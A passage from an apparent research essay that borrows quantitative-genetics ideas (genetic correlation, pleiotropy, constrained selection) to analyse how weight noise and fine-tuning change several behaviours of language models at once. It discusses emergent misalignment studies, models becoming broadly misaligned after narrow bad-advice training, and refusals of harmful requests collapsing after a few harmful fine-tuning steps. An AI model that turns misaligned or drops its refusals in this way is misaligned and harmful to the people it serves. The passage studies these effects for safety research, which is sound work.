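Pass-or-fail tests cause a different problem. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added noise to Qwen2.5-7B, another open model. Its scores for maths and general knowledge did not change up to a σ of 0.0015. Its coding score fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.74 at a σ of 0.004, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Measures based on the probability of an answer changed smoothly. With pass-or-fail tests, researchers may therefore find no covariance at low noise, because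 the scores don't vary, and very strong covariance at high noise, because some copies have stopped working.

Mixing different amounts of noise can also create a false correlation. Suppose half the copies get weak noise, which lowers two scores by one point on average, and half get strong noise, which lowers both by five. Within each group, the scores vary independently with a standard deviation of two points. Across all the copies, however, their correlation is 0.5. Pooling lines with different mutation rates can create a false genetic correlation in the same way.

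### Nearly every weight affects nearly every output

In genetics, it is hard to determine whether every mutation affects every trait, but the equivalent claim about neural networks is nearly true by construction. A language model uses most of its weights to calculate each output, so changing one weight usually changes every output at least slightly. Exceptions include weights that represent a word missing from the prompt and parts that some models use only for certain texts. Over a varied set of prompts, however, few weights have no effect.

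Dufour and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. When they added noise to a single component of a model's first block of layers, task scores varied between copies of the model, whichever component they chose. Each component contained many weights, so the experiments did not test single weights.

Finding that a weight affects two behaviours is therefore almost no evidence of an important shared mechanism. The size and direction of the effects matter much more. If two gradients are unrelated, the cosine between them is typically about 1/√n, where n is the number of weights, or 0.03 for a thousand weights and 0.00003 for a billion. It is larger if a few weights have most of the effect. A cosine of 0.01 in a billion-weight model could be far too large to be chance, yet changes in one behaviour would explain only 0.01% of the variance in the other.

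### Experiments with noisy copies

No one appears to have reported the covariance between two particular behaviours across randomly perturbed language models. Gan and Isola (2026) come closest in *Neural Thickets*. They made 500 noisy copies (σ = 0.001) of Qwen2.5 models of several sizes and gave each copy seven tests. Four tests covered maths, and the other three covered programming, ordering the sentences of a story, and classifying chemical reactions. They ranked the copies on each test, correlated the ranks for each pair of tests, and subtracted the average correlation from 1.

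This number rose with model size, so copies of larger models that did well on one test were less likely to do well on the others. Gan and Isola conclude that large models are surrounded by "specialists", small changes to the weights that improve one ability and often harm others.

The average correlation can be low even when some tests are strongly correlated. If each of the six pairs of maths tests had a correlation of 0.7 and the other 15 pairs had none, the average would be 0.2.

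Measurement error may also explain much of the low average. In Dufour and colleagues' experiments on a number puzzle called Countdown, the best copy gained 11 points on the 200 questions used to choose it, but only 2.4 points on new ones. On new questions, top-ranked copies averaged 69.7%, against 69.4% for copies chosen at random, so most of the apparent differences between copies were luck. If only a fifth of the variance in each of two scores is real, a true correlation of 0.9 will be measured as 0.18. Gan and Isola also sampled their copies' words partly at random, which adds more error.

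This could explain some of the trend with size. Chen and colleagues found that larger models withstand more noise before their scores change. If the real differences between copies are smaller in larger models, luck makes up more of the variation in scores and the correlations shrink. Researchers could check this by splitting each test in half and correlating the scores on the two halves.

Gan and Isola's program restarted the random number generator for each block of weights, so blocks of the same shape received identical noise. For weights in matching positions, εᵢεⱼ then averages σ² instead of zero, which adds terms like those from LD. Two behaviours that depend on different layers could therefore seem to share a mechanism. Gan and Isola found that independent noise made little difference to accuracy on Countdown (55.6% instead of 54.0%, after combining the answers of the best copies),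 but this doesn't show that the correlations between tests would stay the same.

Scores might also be correlated for a superficial reason, such as answer format. Gan and Isola combined the best noisy copies of a 3-billion-weight model and tested the combination on school maths problems. It gained 19.0% of the test questions by fixing the format of answers the original model already had right, and 12.3% by solving problems the original had got wrong. Three of the maths tests asked for answers in the same format, so noise that improved formatting could raise all three scores without improving the maths. Dufour and colleagues obtained similar gains on most reasoning tests without changing any weights, by adding a fixed random bias to the model's preference for each word.

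Random changes to a network's weights rarely produce a specific new behaviour. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, searched for nine behaviours in 18 models, including answering in a given language and returning only the last word of the input. They tried 300 random changes to the weights at several noise levels, kept the 20 best, and tested those on new prompts. They had also measured how much a weight change that produced each behaviour could vary and still produce it. The search succeeded in 17% of cases in the quarter with the most room for variation and in none in the quarter with the least.

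### Why fine-tuning can give a different answer

In principle, a very small training step should give the same correlation as noise. If developers reward the two behaviours with strengths β₁ and β₂, and move the weights a small distance η along β₁g₁ + β₂g₂, the scores change by:

Δf₁ = η(g₁·g₁β₁ + g₁·g₂β₂)

Δf₂ = η(g₁·g₂β₁ + g₂·g₂β₂)

This is the multivariate selection equation, with the products of the gradients in place of the G matrix. If the developers reward only the first behaviour, the second changes cos φ times as much as the first, when each change is divided by the length of that behaviour's gradient.

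Actual fine-tuning differs in that it follows the gradient for a set of example answers, which may show other behaviours besides the intended one. Common training algorithms also scale the steps differently for different weights, and the gradients change over the course of training. These differences may help explain why Hunter and colleagues found that raising trait A often affected trait B quite differently from how raising trait B affected trait A.

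In a model with seven billion weights, a random change is nearly at right angles to any particular gradient, and typically only about 1/84,000 of its length lies along that gradient. Noise therefore has to be far larger than a training step along the gradient to have the same effect on a behaviour, and the straight-line approximation may no longer hold for changes that large.

Chen and colleagues moved a model's weights the same distance in random directions and in fine-tuning directions. Under random noise, Qwen2.5-7B kept refusing harmful requests over about the same range in which it kept its general knowledge. When they instead moved the weights along the direction produced by ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples, its refusals collapsed quickly, while its general knowledge, maths and coding remained intact. The noise experiment alone would have made safety and general ability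 look much harder to separate than they were.

Gröger and colleagues found a similar contrast in activations. They trained constant shifts that produced particular behaviours when added to a model's activations, then rotated the shifts. A rotation of 50° typically halved the effect. For traits such as answering in a certain language or persona, 26° was enough when the rotation was towards the shift for another trait. A shift rotated by 26° keeps 90% of its length in the original direction, so the loss must come mainly from interference by the other trait. The traits may share a mechanism, or one language or persona may simply displace the other in the answer.

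### Repeating the fine-tuning

Developers can also fine-tune a model several times with different random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the training examples. The resulting models correspond to replicate selected lines.

Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) did this with 12 open models with between 8 billion and 671 billion weights, and evaluated more than a million responses. They reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models consistently became broadly misaligned across seeds. Larger models were more susceptible.

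The differences between seeds show that learning the narrow task does not always lead to broad misalignment. The two could still share a mechanism, just as replicate lines can respond differently to selection even when the same loci affect both traits. A correlation across seeds would also be ambiguous, because runs in which training went further could show more of both behaviours even if separate weights were responsible.

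*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and compares them with models trained on matched harmless data. Models with the same overall rate of misalignment could have quite different rates of the individual behaviours. This is hard to explain if fine-tuning only turns a single mechanism up or down, although the same mechanism might act differently in different base models. The datasets are not a random sample of possible changes, so correlations between the eight behaviours would partly reflect which datasets the researchers chose.

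### Training one behaviour while holding another fixed

Suppose developers want to raise f₁ without changing f₂. To a first approximation, they can do so by removing from g₁ the part that lies along g₂:

u = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

Moving the weights along u leaves f₂ unchanged because u is at right angles to g₂. For a step of fixed length, the gain in f₁ is sin φ = √(1 − cos² φ) times what it would be if f₂ were free to change.

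For example, let g₁ be (1, 0) and g₂ be (0.85, 0.53), so the cosine between them is 0.85. A step of length 1 along g₁ raises f₁ by 1 and f₂ by 0.85. A step of about the same length along (0.53, −0.85) raises f₁ by 0.53 and leaves f₂ unchanged. Keeping f₂ unchanged therefore reduces the gain in f₁ by 47%.

| Cosine between the gradients | Gain kept with a step of fixed length | Step length needed for the full gain |
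|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 1.2 |
| 0.85 | 53% | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 14% | 7.1 |
| 1 | 0% | No step is long enough |

Separation is impossible only if the cosine is exactly 1 or −1, which is very unlikely with billions of weights. Separating two behaviours therefore does not show that they had separate causes. Selection likewise separated the lengths of radish filaments and tubes despite a genetic correlation of 0.85, probably caused by pleiotropy. In a network, training might leave a shared mechanism in place and add a second change that cancels its effect on f₂.

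How much farther the weights must move under the constraint is more informative than whether training succeeds. A developer could measure this by producing the same change in f₁ with and without the constraint. A much longer distance with the constraint would suggest that the easiest way to change f₁ also changes f₂.

### Narrow misbehaviour without the broad kind

When Haseeb and Tahir trained models on bad medical, financial or sports advice without trying to prevent broader misalignment, the models gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of prompts outside those subjects, respectively.

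Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule, which sets the size of the training steps at each stage. They tried 29 schedules on one model and one subject. None gave better broad alignment while fitting the narrow examples at least as well. However, a schedule doesn't penalize broad misalignment, so this failure is only weak evidence about what a direct constraint could achieve.

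Stopping early worked better for Schreiber and Goldstein, because models often learned the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned. With medical training data, stopping early kept models from becoming generally untruthful in 67% of cases. The effects were harder to separate when the training subject was closer in meaning to the broader behaviour. A single mechanism could still produce both behaviours if the narrow one needs less of it, as in the earlier example of merged models.

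Mixing harmless examples into the training data also acts as a constraint. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* investigates why studies disagree about whether this works, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. No single property of the harmless data explained the disagreement. Much of it came from the evaluation, because longer test prompts substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment. So a constraint can seem to hold with prompts of one length and fail with another.

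If developers remove the constraint and stop training, the weights stay where they are. In the fruit flies selected for a different relationship between wing size and vein length, by contrast, natural selection probably helped to restore the old relationship. If developers instead continue training on the narrow examples alone, each step again follows g₁. With a cosine of 0.85, broad misalignment should start to return, unless the model already fits the examples so well that little is left to learn.

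After mixed training, developers can leave out the harmless examples and track both the narrow behaviour and broad misalignment as training continues. If broad misalignment returns quickly, that would suggest that the gradients for the two behaviours still point in similar directions. If it does not return while the narrow behaviour keeps growing, the mixed training has probably changed how the model produces the narrow behaviour. Early stopping and different learning schedules don't allow this test, because they impose no constraint that developers could remove.
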